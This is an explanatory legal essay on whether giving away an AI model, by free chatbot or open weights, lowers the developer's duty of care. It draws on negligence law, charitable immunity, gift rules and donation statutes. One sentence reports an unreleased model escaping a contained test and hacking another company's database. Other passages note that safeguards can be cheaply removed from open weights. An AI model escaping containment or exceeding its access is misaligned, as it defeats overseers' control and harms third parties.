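# Does releasing an AI model for free change the duty of care its developer owes?

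## Duty of care, and what it means to release a model for free

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. Drivers owe one to other road users, and doctors owe one to their patients. Courts have begun to consider when developers of AI models owe one. Many of these models are free to use. Suppose a developer sells access to a model by subscription, offers it as a free chatbot, and publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download and run. In each case, someone asks the model for the safe daily dose of a common painkiller, gets a figure several times too high, takes that much and suffers liver damage. Does the developer owe the injured person the same care in all three cases?

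Most of the answer lies in the law of negligence, which imposes liability for harm caused by a breach of a duty of care. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law-review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. For England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics, has published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Its main conclusion, as summarised in the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, is that negligence will most likely provide the framework where no contract settles who bears a loss. Courts in both places have decided few cases about AI so far, so much of what follows is general law applied to AI.

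### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements. The developer must have owed a duty of care to people like the claimant. It must have breached that duty by taking too little care. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the law compensates. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence, as Choi (2024) points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*.

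Causation can be hard to prove. The patient must show that the developer's fault led to the model's answer, as well as that they would have taken a safe dose without that answer. If the fault was skipping a safety test, the patient must show that the test would have exposed the error and led the developer to correct or withhold the model. Some scholars doubt that claimants can show this about systems whose inner workings nobody can trace. Ramakrishnan replies that US courts often relax the burden once carelessness is clear. For example, when a manufacturer gave no warning, courts may presume that the user would have heeded one. US law also requires "proximate" cause, which excludes harm too remote or unforeseeable to hold the defendant responsible for. Choi thinks developers have a fair argument on this point when a third party has retrained the model, but a poor one when they blame the model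 itself as an independent actor.

### Whether a duty exists, and how much care it demands

Releasing a model for free could affect the answer to either of these questions, with different consequences. In the United States, a judge decides whether a duty exists, usually for a whole category of cases. If there is no duty, the claim fails, however careless the defendant was. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Judges make exceptions for policy reasons. For example, they have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

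The standard of care is how much care the duty requires. The default is reasonable care, judged objectively, so the law holds a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver to the same standard on the road. Choi applies this standard to AI. Everyone who builds models, "from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert", would have to know what a reasonably prudent builder knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, nor would following the industry's habits if the whole industry lagged behind, but nobody would have to adopt cutting-edge research. American courts, however, judge doctors by the customs of their profession, and some laws impose liability only for gross negligence, an especially serious lack of care. A legislature that wanted to favour free models could therefore abolish the duty, which would leave the liver patient with no negligence claim, or lower the standard,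 which would leave a claim only for the worst conduct.

Choi sees one way free distribution might defeat a duty in US law. Free services spread widely and may injure distant people whom nobody could foresee at the time of release, and some courts might hold that the developer owes them no duty. But this argument depends on how widely a service spreads, so it would apply equally to a paid service with as many users. It also hardly applies to someone who asks a chatbot a medical question, because that person is not a distant victim.

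A system's purpose matters more in English law. According to A&O Shearman's account of the taskforce's statement, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks, is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. This limit, too, depends on the breadth of possible uses, not the price. It may protect developers less than it appears to, because questions about medicines are among the most predictable that people ask a chatbot.

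### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a US federal appeals decision about a barge loaded with flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore. A tug's crew, working among the moored vessels, set the barge adrift, and it sank. Should its owner have kept somebody aboard? Judge Learned Hand put the matter in terms of three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss if it happens (L). Reasonable care requires the precaution if

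B < P × L

Strictly, the right-hand side should be the expected harm the precaution would prevent, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. English courts weigh the same considerations without using a formula.

The formula does not include the price charged. Testing the model's answers about painkillers costs the developer the same whether or not users pay, and an overdose does the same damage. A price of zero can matter indirectly, by attracting more users and so making it likelier that somebody gets hurt, but that is a reason for more care. The manner of release matters more directly, because a developer that cannot correct a model after release can rely only on the precautions it took beforehand. Estimating P, the probability of harm, is difficult for a general-purpose model.

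The generosity of a free release counts only through the benefit it brings the public. Restricting or withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits, and a court can treat that loss as part of the burden of taking precautions. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly on this ground. Developers do not capture all the good their models do, so a rule that made them pay for every harm regardless of fault would push them to hold back valuable capabilities. A free model may well provide more uncaptured benefit than a paid one, but a paid model's benefits to outsiders count on the same terms.

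### Defective products, broken promises and lost money

Strict product liability, which covers harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless, depends on commerce in a way that negligence does not. In the United States it generally reaches those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that publishes a model's weights without adequate testing, after which the model induces a teenager who downloaded it to self-harm. Product liability arguably applies if the developer published the weights for commercial advantage, for example to increase demand for something else it sells, and almost certainly does not apply otherwise. Negligence would cover both cases unless a court made an exception. Strict liability is narrower still in English law. The Consumer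 Protection Act 1987 can cover AI built into a physical object, such as a self-driving car, but as A&O Shearman reports, it generally does not cover a model that people simply download or use online. The Law Commission has announced a review of how the Act treats pure software.

A warranty is a contractual promise of quality. If the model falls short of that promise, the customer can sue without showing that the developer was careless. Because the claim depends on the contract, someone who isn't a party to it ordinarily can't bring one. The subscriber in the painkiller example may therefore have a warranty claim, but the person who downloaded the weights probably accepted a licence that includes no warranty.

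Whether a developer owes a duty also depends on the kind of loss. Pure economic loss is loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The liver patient's lost wages don't count, because they follow from an injury. If the model had instead given bad tax advice that led to a penalty, the whole loss would be purely economic, and many US courts would dismiss the claim. According to Choi, they do so because such losses are diffuse and hard to measure, liability could be unlimited, and the parties could have divided the risk by contract. A minority of US courts allow recovery where they can confine it to an identifiable group, and the rule does not apply to claims for professional malpractice. The gap could be large for AI. If a developer's negligence leads its automated sales agent to defraud a customer, existing American negligence law provides no duty and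 so no remedy. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to extend the duty to conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it. The argument about contracts is also weaker for free models, because a paying business can try to negotiate a promise about the outputs, while someone who downloads a free model has to accept the licence as written.

### Free, open and disclaimed

Discussions of "free" AI often conflate three features of a release: nobody pays, anybody can download the weights, and the developer disclaims liability. Each can occur without the others. A health charity might run a chatbot on its own computers without releasing the weights, charge nothing and accept liability for its answers. A company might publish its weights for anyone to download, charge every business that runs them and guarantee the model's performance. An ordinary paid subscription may come "as is", meaning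 the supplier does not promise quality.

The word "free" is also ambiguous. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, recall that the free software movement uses it as in "free speech", not "free beer", to describe what users may do with a program rather than what they pay for it. By that measure, many open models are only partly free. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.2 for download but not the training data, and its licence prohibited certain uses and barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without Meta's permission. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, later proposed the term "open spectrum AI" for systems that are open to some degree.

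An open-weight release reduces the developer's control over its model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, check users' ages, suspend accounts and correct faults. It can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded, and in practice nobody can recall those copies. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which Nobel and colleagues estimate would cost a determined bad actor less than $200. However, outside researchers can also examine the model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and may find dangers that the developer missed.

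In the painkiller example, the subscription and the free chatbot differ in price, but the developer has nearly the same control over both and can correct the dosage answer for all their users on the same afternoon. The download is also free, but the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

The model in the example misbehaved, meaning that it did something harmful its user had not asked for. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with a model's help, as when a poisoner asks for a lethal dose. Ramakrishnan recounts a case of misbehaviour from July 2026, when a model that OpenAI had not released escaped from a contained test and hacked into another company's database.

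Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable under English law for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce thinks liability for a bad actor's misuse is unlikely unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. The taskforce compares the developer of such a system to a knife-maker, who knows that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. American law on misuse is less clear. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers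 should never be liable for misuse, but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty of care to avoid suppressing useful models.

The condition about power to prevent misuse can help either side when a model's weights are open. The developer can argue that it could no longer stop anyone after publication, and a claimant can reply that it had that power until then and that publishing was the failure. Open weights also make it harder to separate misuse from misbehaviour. If a stranger strips out a model's safeguards and passes it on, and the altered model then recommends a lethal dose to an innocent user, the harm involves both the stranger's tampering and the model's misbehaviour.

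### Reduced, equal or distinct obligations

One possible answer is that developers who give models away should owe a lower duty of care. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems from liability to encourage their growth, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. A milder version would keep the duty but hold such developers liable only for gross negligence. The subscriber with liver damage could then recover for ordinary carelessness, but the person who downloaded the model for free would bear the loss or look for someone else to sue. More developers would presumably be willing to publish their models.

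Equal obligations would put all three injured users under the same rule. Choi (2026) argues for this in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, saying that liability should not depend on openness and that special treatment for open source revives a discredited theory of charitable immunity. Under this rule, developers would have to budget for testing and lawsuits even for models that earned nothing, and some might decide not to release them.

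Under distinct obligations, what the duty requires would depend on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a hosted model, paid or free, might have to monitor its use and correct faults promptly. A developer that publishes weights would not have to do this, because it cannot monitor or correct copies on other people's computers. But it might have to test the model more thoroughly before release, including how it behaves once someone has removed its safeguards. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) defend a broader kind of variation, in which negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation would govern different uses of AI and different harms.

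Applying the same duty of care to all developers differs less than it seems from creating a distinct duty for those who release models for free. Reasonable care already depends on the circumstances, so a jury applying one standard to everybody could still expect more testing before a release that nobody can undo. Much of the disagreement is over whether a legislature should specify those precautions before the release or a court should do so after somebody has been hurt.

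## Charity and unpaid help: Georgetown College v. Hughes (1942)

Choi objects that special treatment for open-source AI would revive charitable immunity, a rule that excused charities from paying people whom their staff had carelessly injured. American courts began to adopt the rule in 1876 and mostly gave it up from the 1940s on. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote the opinion that did most to discredit it, in a case about an injury caused by a swinging door.

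### The nurse and the hospital

Susan Hughes was working at Georgetown University's hospital as a paying patient's private nurse. She had just walked past the door of a ward when a student nurse, hurrying to fetch something, pushed it open without looking. The door hit Hughes in the back and threw her more than eight feet, disabling her permanently. A jury found the student negligent. The hospital contested that finding, but mainly argued that a charity need not pay for its employees' carelessness.

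In *Hughes v. President of Georgetown College*, the trial judge, Proctor (1940), ruled for Hughes because she was not a beneficiary of the charity. He also noted that the hospital was insured against such claims for up to $25,000. All six appeal judges upheld the award, but three of them went no further than Proctor. The other three favoured making charities liable to everyone, for reasons set out by Rutledge (1942) in *President & Directors of Georgetown College v. Hughes*. Their view therefore never had a majority on that court, and its later influence came from the quality of Rutledge's argument.

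Rutledge began with the individual doctor, who must be careful even when treating a poor patient for free. "Charity and gratuity generally go to motive, not to duty," he wrote. Yet if a doctor and a hospital both treated the patient for free and both were careless, the doctor had to pay and the hospital did not. Rutledge saw that generosity could not explain the difference, because the doctor was generous too, and the amount of charity could not explain it either, because some doctors spent half their careers on unpaid work. He thought that if the law exempted only one of them, it should exempt the individual, because institutions survive losses that would ruin a person.

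Defenders of immunity said that donors had meant their money for the sick, not for claimants. Rutledge replied that companies have to pay for their negligence even though no company's charter authorises it. Defenders also feared that damages would drain charities' funds and discourage gifts. Rutledge had seen no statistics showing that charities fared worse in the states that made them pay, and he pointed out that a charity could insure itself. It would then pay only the premium, which had to be weighed against an injured person's whole loss. He may have been too confident that the cost was small. Hospital room rates later tended to rise more in states that abolished immunity than in states that kept it, although the size of the effect varied greatly and states that abolished it after federal funding of medical care began showed no discernible effect.

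Many states had compromised by letting outsiders, but not beneficiaries, sue a charity. One justification was that patients who accept charitable care implicitly give up the right to sue over it. Rutledge called this a fiction, because some patients arrive unconscious, small children cannot give up legal rights, and sick adults expect "care, not carelessness". In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce even a written waiver of this kind. Some states also let paying patients sue. Rutledge thought it least defensible of all to deny a remedy only to non-paying patients, since the charity existed for them and they could least afford the loss.

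*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) describes a similar belief that survives in software, that people who pay nothing for a program must accept it as they find it. Rutledge's answer works best for bodily injury. Someone who accepts a free meal has not agreed to food poisoning, even if they may have to put up with bland food.

### How immunity spread and collapsed

The American rule grew out of a misreading of English law. In *Feoffees of Heriot's Hospital v Ross* (1846), Lord Cottenham remarked that paying damages out of a charitable trust would divert the money from the donor's purposes. But the claimant complained of being excluded from the charity's benefits, not of an injury, and the judges assumed that the trustees would pay personally for their own wrongs. An English court applied a similar idea to unpaid public bodies in 1861, but English courts had repudiated it by 1871. Five years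 later a Massachusetts court adopted the 1861 rule for a hospital. Rutledge and Fisch (1964), in *Charitable Liability for Tort*, both concluded that the court was apparently unaware that the rule was no longer law in England. The rule was also harsher in America, because charities there were usually corporations with no trustees to sue, so often the only person an injured claimant could sue was the careless employee.

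According to Choi, seven states had adopted charitable immunity by 1900, twenty-five by 1920 and about forty by 1938. Many of the forty must have given only partial protection, because in 1942 Rutledge found only eleven states with full immunity. Thirteen let strangers sue but not beneficiaries. Colorado and Tennessee made a charity pay if it had insurance.

Most states abandoned charitable immunity in the decades after *Georgetown*. Choi attributes this partly to a wider shift in tort law towards compensating victims, and partly to liability insurance, which had become cheap and easy to buy. Courts also accepted Rutledge's argument that it was odd to excuse a charity but not a charitable person. Some immunity survives, and USLAW's *The Charitable Immunity Doctrine in the United States* describes how it varies considerably from state to state. Massachusetts, the first state to adopt the rule,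 replaced it with a cap on damages. The disability advocacy group COFAR puts the cap at $20,000 and wants the state to raise or abolish it. Legislatures have also passed narrower protections for particular kinds of giving, such as food donations.

### Unpaid services and a free lighthouse

Once charities lost their immunity, they came under the same rules as everybody else. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), the predecessor of the Third, sets out the US rules for unpaid services and gifts. It is not legislation, and state courts can depart from it.

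Section 323 covers anyone who undertakes, "gratuitously or for consideration", to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property. They are liable for physical harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk of harm, or if the harm happened because the other person relied on the undertaking. Suppose somebody offers to test a neighbour's smoke alarms, forgets, and lets the neighbour believe they work. The volunteer had no duty to offer, but may be liable if the neighbour is burned in a fire and would otherwise have tested the alarms.

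The Supreme Court applied the same idea to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). A tug had run aground on Chandeleur Island, and seawater had damaged the fertiliser on its barge. The companies that bore the loss blamed the Coast Guard, which runs such lights as a public service. They alleged that the light had failed because of a loose connection, that nobody had checked it for more than three weeks, and that nobody had warned ships it was out. Justice Frankfurter, writing for five of the nine justices, accepted that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a light. But once it had done so and mariners relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep the light working, to notice if it went out, and then to repair it or warn ships.

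The justices disagreed mainly about whether Congress had allowed claims of this kind against the government. Frankfurter treated the underlying tort principle as elementary. Because the case had not yet gone to trial, the Court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether the Coast Guard had been careless. The dissent mentioned that navigators had notice that the light was "unwatched", which might have mattered a good deal at trial because it bears on how far a captain could reasonably rely on the light.

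### Gifts and loans of dangerous things

Unlike a lighthouse keeper, who provides a continuing service, a person who gives something away may have nothing more to do with it. Under § 405, someone who gives or lends an object has the same liability as any other supplier if they know or have reason to know that it is likely to be dangerous in its intended use. In practice, this is mostly a duty to warn. In *Villanueva v. Nowlin*, a New Mexico decision, Wood (1966) quotes the test in § 388, which makes a supplier liable if it knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think that users would notice it, and failed to take reasonable care to tell them.

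In that case, a company lent out a welding machine with no doors over its fan, and a worker slipped and put a hand into the blades. The claim failed because anybody could see that the doors were missing. The North Carolina Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Gibbs v. Gaimel* (1962). A car's owner knew that the engine could race and that patting the accelerator would stop it, but let somebody else drive without mentioning either fact. The accelerator jammed, and the crash permanently injured the driver. A wrong dose from an AI model is more like the accelerator than the fan, because it looks the same as a correct one to the person asking.

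The Restatement elsewhere defines "reason to know" narrowly, as having information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. "Should know" is broader and can include facts a person would have to go and find out. A giver under § 405 therefore has no general duty to test the gift. The North Carolina court used a wider formula, which also covered dangers that a prudent owner should have known about. In *Davis v. Sanderman* (1938), an Iowa case, a man lent a machine to a neighbour and gained only the satisfaction of helping. The court saw nothing dangerous about the machine, but it would have applied the § 388 test if it had.

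Manufacturers get no such allowance. Under § 406, which Choi quotes, a manufacturer that gives or lends its product in the course of its business is "subject to the same liability as if he had sold the chattel" (a movable object). It must therefore design and test a free sample as carefully as the version it sells. In California, a free loan made to induce a purchase can likewise carry the same duty of reasonable care as a paid hire, because both sides stand to benefit, according to *CACI No. 1224. Negligence*, Justia's page on one of the state's standard jury instructions.

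These sections were written with physical objects in mind, and courts have not settled whether downloaded model weights qualify. A judge who thought they didn't could still apply the sections by analogy, or rely on the general duty of care owed by anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm.

### Where money does matter in American law

Strict liability under the Second Restatement depended on selling. Under section 402A, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, "one who sells" a defective product was liable despite taking all possible care, but only if they were in the business of selling such products. A homemaker who once sold a neighbour a jar of jam was not covered. The section's own wording excludes non-sellers. Choi cites comment l for this exclusion, but that comment is about the injured user, who need not have bought the product and may have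 received it as a gift.

The products liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has since superseded § 402A, and it covers commercial distributors as well as sellers. Its § 20 defines distributors to include businesses that provide products without selling them in order to promote some other commercial activity. If courts treat AI models as products, a company that publishes one to attract customers to its paid cloud service could fall within that definition, but an amateur who shares one for fun would not.

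Payment also matters when careless information causes only financial loss, such as a bad investment caused by a free answer about a company's accounts. Section 552 covers this kind of loss. It imposes a duty on people who supply information to guide others in business transactions, but only if they do so in the course of their business, profession or employment, or in another transaction in which they have a pecuniary interest (a financial stake). The interest can be indirect. An accountant who charges nothing for a report may still have one, but a lawyer who gives a friend an offhand opinion in the street does not. Even a professional owes this duty only to a limited group whom the information is meant to guide. Section 311 covers physical harm from careless false information, such as an overdose caused by a free answer about painkillers, and its text requires neither payment nor a pecuniary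 interest.

### English law: who took on the task

English courts reached a similar position on unpaid work long before a general law of negligence existed. In *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), Bernard agreed to move some casks of brandy from one London cellar to another for nothing, and carelessly broke one. He was free to refuse the job, but once he started it he was liable for doing it badly.

Chief Justice Holt used the case to set out different levels of care for people in charge of someone else's goods, depending on who benefits. Someone who stored a friend's goods as a favour was liable only for gross neglect, while the strictest care was owed by anyone who borrowed goods for free. In an example reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, a borrower who asked to ride a horse west but took it north had to pay for any accident on the way. Holt's rules held unpaid helpers to a lower standard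 in some cases, much as modern gross-negligence statutes do. Later English courts have largely replaced Holt's levels with reasonable care in the circumstances.

*Hedley Byrne & Co v Heller & Partners* (1963) extended liability to financial loss from careless statements. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank supplied a favourable reference free of charge. The client then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a bank could owe a duty of care without a contract or a fee if it had assumed responsibility for the answer. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". Lord Devlin thought payment was good evidence that the recipient was relying on the adviser, and that without payment a court must take more care to distinguish professional relationships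 from social ones.

*Burgess v Lejonvarn* (2017) tested that distinction in a dispute between friends. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Love thy neighbour?* (2017), the Burgesses wanted to landscape their Hampstead garden but worried about a well-known designer's prices. Their friend Basia Lejonvarn, an architect, managed the project for free. They fell out over the cost and quality of the work, and the Burgesses sued. The Court of Appeal held that she had owed them a duty of reasonable skill and care in the services she provided.

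According to Fenwick Elliott's *Lejonvarn v Burgess & Anr*, the court found that Lejonvarn owed a duty of care because of the length and cost of the project, her professional approach to it, and her hope of being paid for later design work. Mondaq's *The perils of providing services free of charge* contrasts her with a professional who offers a friend an opinion over dinner, who will probably owe no duty. Lejonvarn had no obligation to do the work, only to do what she did carefully. At the trial in 2018 the judge found that she had done so, and the Burgesses' claim failed even though they had established that she owed them a duty.

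These two cases concern financial loss, where English courts need a special reason to impose a duty. They impose one more readily when a person suffers injury. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which established the modern law, the woman who fell ill had drunk ginger beer that a friend bought for her.

### German law: a lower standard for donors

Under § 521 of the German Civil Code, a donor is responsible only for intent and gross negligence. The reason is close to the one Rutledge rejected, that a person who gives without return should not bear the same risks as a seller. Section 599 sets the same limit for people who lend things free, and under § 524 a donor must normally pay for harm from a defect in the gift only if the donor fraudulently concealed it. Companies can benefit from the rule too.

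Till Jaeger and Axel Metzger, who wrote a standard German handbook on open-source software, treat the free supply of such software as a gift. Most open-source licences try to exclude all liability. German law does not allow standard terms to go that far, and Jaeger and Metzger conclude that the statutory rules for donors then apply. Under § 521 of the Civil Code, a programmer who carelessly left a flaw in a free program would be liable to the person who downloaded it only if the carelessness was gross. Other writers doubt that a licence is a gift at all, because the Code defines a gift as something that enriches another person out of the giver's own assets, and a programmer who lets everyone use a program still has it. The answer also depends on whether the supply is truly free. Since 2022, under § 516a, the lenient rules on defects have not applied when a consumer gives a business personal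 data in return for a digital product, though § 521 still applies.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1984 that the limit in § 521 can protect a donor against a tort claim as well as a claim based on the gift. A processing company had given a farmer free potato pulp, which harmed the bulls he fed it to. The court applied § 521 to the company's failure to warn about the pulp. It extended the limit to the parallel tort claim because the farmer could otherwise have relied on ordinary negligence, leaving the donor with little protection. Critics reply that a gift lowers what recipients may expect of the thing itself, not the care that others owe to their bodies and property. The limit also applies only between donor and recipient, so a stranger injured by the free program could bring an ordinary tort claim under § 823, for which simple negligence is enough.

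### A company and a hobbyist

Suppose the model in the painkiller example came from an American company that publishes its weights free as part of its business. § 406 suggests that the company owed the patient who suffered liver damage the same care as a seller, including proper testing. Having given the model away is no defense for the company or, in most states, for a non-profit laboratory. If the patient used the company's free chatbot instead, the lighthouse case, *Indian Towing*, also supports a continuing duty. The company need not offer a chatbot, but while people rely on it for answers, the company should look for faults and either correct them or warn users. The company cannot repair weights that people have already downloaded, but it could still announce a fault it had discovered, as the Coast Guard could have announced that the light was out. However, *Indian Towing* concerned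 a service and does not settle whether somebody who has merely published a thing must keep warning people about it.

The company is less likely to be liable for purely financial losses. Its commercial motive would probably satisfy the first condition of § 552, but a member of the public asking about personal taxes is not engaged in a business transaction or part of a limited group the company meant to guide. In England, an assumption of responsibility is harder to prove against a developer that publishes weights, because it usually does not know who will use them, whereas the Burgesses' friend knew her clients and worked on one garden. In Germany, a person who downloaded the model might have to show gross negligence even for a physical injury, if the release counted as a gift.

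Now suppose the publisher is an unpaid hobbyist who has retrained an open model to answer medical questions and shares it online. If the hobbyist has seen the model double the dose of a common drug, § 405 suggests a duty to warn, because users will not notice the error. If the hobbyist never checked, the known-danger rule gives the patient little help. A court might still apply the general duty of care, since the hobbyist made the altered model rather than just passing on someone else's. Choi would then expect the precautions of a reasonably prudent builder, paid or not.

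Much of the case against immunity rested on insurance, and that argument applies better to a company or a university hospital than to a hobbyist. Choi concedes that the average open-source contributor probably has neither liability insurance nor enough money to compensate a victim. Rutledge thought individual volunteers deserved protection more than institutions did, and Congress has since given them some. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 limits the liability of people who volunteer for non-profit organisations, but not that of the organisations. Someone who publishes a model independently of any organisation does not qualify.

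## Donated food, blood and code: a lower standard set by statute

When American courts abandoned charitable immunity, legislatures worried that the threat of lawsuits would discourage giving. They passed statutes for particular gifts and givers, which reduced liability without removing it. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi uses the food and blood laws to argue for a similar approach to software that people give away.

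### Food

American law was strict about food before it was strict about most other products. Courts treated a sale of food as including a promise that it was fit to eat, and in the early twentieth century they began letting people sue manufacturers they had never dealt with. The 1961 draft of § 402A, the Second Restatement's rule on strict product liability, covered only food. Courts made no exception for free food, although a soup kitchen might have escaped liability as a charity.

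In 1977 California passed a law to protect food donors, and within ten years all fifty states had one. As Choi recounts, the laws differed on how badly a donor had to behave to lose protection. In California, donors lost it only for gross negligence or a wilful act. Some states ruled out only strict liability, so donors still had to take ordinary care, and others held donors liable if they knew or should have known that the food was harmful. A company donating food nationwide had to deal with all these rules, and fear of liability kept Walmart from donating. In 1990 Congress offered the states a model law, but by 1996 only one state had adopted it. Congress then enacted the model almost word for word as a federal statute, the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act.

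The Act protects anyone, including a company, who in good faith gives "apparently wholesome food" to a non-profit organisation for people in need. It also protects the non-profit. Food qualifies if it meets the legal standards for quality and labelling, even if it is too old, misshapen or plentiful to sell. Donors lose the protection if their gross negligence or intentional misconduct injures or kills somebody who receives the food.

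The exception for gross negligence is narrower than it sounds, because the Act defines gross negligence as conscious conduct by a person who "knew that the conduct was likely to be harmful" to someone's health. A grocer who failed to notice a broken refrigerator for a week might not meet that definition, however serious the lapse. The injured person could still argue that the food was never "apparently wholesome", or that the grocer did not act in good faith. But lawyers disagree about whether good faith requires a donor to be reasonable or only honest.

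Courts have had almost no chance to settle these points. The US Department of Justice believes that the Act overrides state laws that demand more of donors, but no court has ruled on it. A scholar who searched in 2006 found no recorded lawsuits against food donors from before or after the Act. Donors therefore seem to have feared lawsuits that hardly ever happened, and the Act may have helped mainly by reassuring them. That reassurance had limits, since Choi reports that surplus food still tends to be destroyed.

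### Blood

For years no test could reliably detect hepatitis in donated blood, and some patients caught it from transfusions. Courts disagreed about whether these patients could sue without proving that anybody had been careless. New York's highest court ruled in *Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital* (1954) that they could not, because a transfusion was part of a medical service and not a sale. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed such suits in *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), treating blood as a product like any other.

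Legislatures sided with New York. Three states had "blood shield" laws in 1965, forty-one had them by 1972, and almost every state has one now. Illinois passed one that overrode *Cunningham*. These laws typically rule out strict liability but let patients sue for negligence. Supporters argued that patients could not do without transfusions, and that strict liability might bankrupt a blood bank that had done everything possible to keep its blood clean.

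The laws that protect blood suppliers do not depend on the blood being free. Donors are usually unpaid, but blood banks and hospitals charge for the blood they supply, and patients nearly always sue them rather than the donor. The laws protect suppliers because the public needs blood and because it carried a risk that no amount of care could remove. A company that charged for an AI model could make the same two arguments as one that gave it away.

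The statutes left open how to judge whether a blood bank had been careless. Many courts treat blood banking as a medical profession and judge blood banks by professional custom, as they do doctors. In *Giorno v. Temple University Hospital* (1995), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania required the patient to prove that the defendant had departed from established blood-banking standards. In *Ray v. American National Red Cross* (1997), the District of Columbia's highest court applied the ordinary standard of reasonable care, which allows a jury to find that the whole industry was careless. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), a case about HIV, the Colorado Supreme Court applied the professional standard but refused to treat compliance with it as conclusive proof of care.

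Some judges stopped deferring to the industry because of its record. Researchers developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma in the late 1960s, but Choi cites evidence that producers did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Critics also blame the shield laws for delaying safer methods of pasteurisation, because suppliers had less to lose by waiting. A rule based on custom would create the same problem for AI if every developer skipped the same safety test.

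### Unpaid people and their organisations

The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, another federal statute, protects volunteers rather than a particular type of donation. People who work unpaid for a non-profit organisation or a government body are generally not liable for harm they cause through ordinary negligence in that work. They remain liable for gross negligence, recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing, and the Act does not cover accidents they cause while driving.

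A programmer who contributes without pay to a non-profit foundation's project could rely on this Act, but the foundation could not, and neither could a company that gives away a model. The Emerson Act protects both a supermarket chain and a family with a spare box of cereal. A legislature that wanted to protect free AI would have to choose between covering only unpaid people and covering anyone who gives a model away. Most of the best-known open models come from companies, so the first option would leave out their developers, while the second would protect some of the richest businesses in the world.

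### Choi's proposal for donated code

Open-source software is code that developers publish for anyone to use and change. One audit cited by Choi found open-source code in 96% of the codebases examined, and high-risk security flaws in 74%. Yet researchers who reviewed the legal scholarship on software liability found no article in favour of extending liability to open-source developers.

The backdoor planted in XZ Utils in 2024 illustrates the risk. XZ Utils is a free data-compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers, and Lasse Collin maintained it alone as an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name JiaT75 spent two years earning Collin's trust, while other accounts pressed him to hand over control. In January 2023, Collin gave JiaT75 the power to change the code. A year later JiaT75 hid the backdoor in a routine update, and another programmer happened to notice it before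 it spread widely.

Choi proposes that people who donate code should be liable for negligence, that platforms hosting code should be liable for their own negligence, and that code shared for research should be exempt.

He leaves open which version of negligence should apply to code donors, but says the choice depends on whether the main problem is too much supply or too little. He suggests that food donors have a lenient standard because food is plentiful and people are outraged to see it wasted. Well-developed safety rules also make it fairly easy to tell when food is unfit to eat. Blood is scarce, people fear contaminated donations, and testing has never been perfect, so blood suppliers must meet the more demanding standard of negligence. Lawmakers who saw a surplus of good code might copy the food laws and hold donors liable only for gross negligence, while those who thought good code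 was scarce and bad code hard to spot might copy the blood laws.

Choi thinks code is more like donated blood than donated food. Free code is abundant, but much of it is poor, and skilled people to maintain it are scarce. More than 60% of open-source projects have only one or two developers, and about 18% of projects stop being maintained in a given year. Because software is so varied and experts disagree about how to build it well, he favours a professional standard, under which a jury would defer to expert evidence of what competent developers do.

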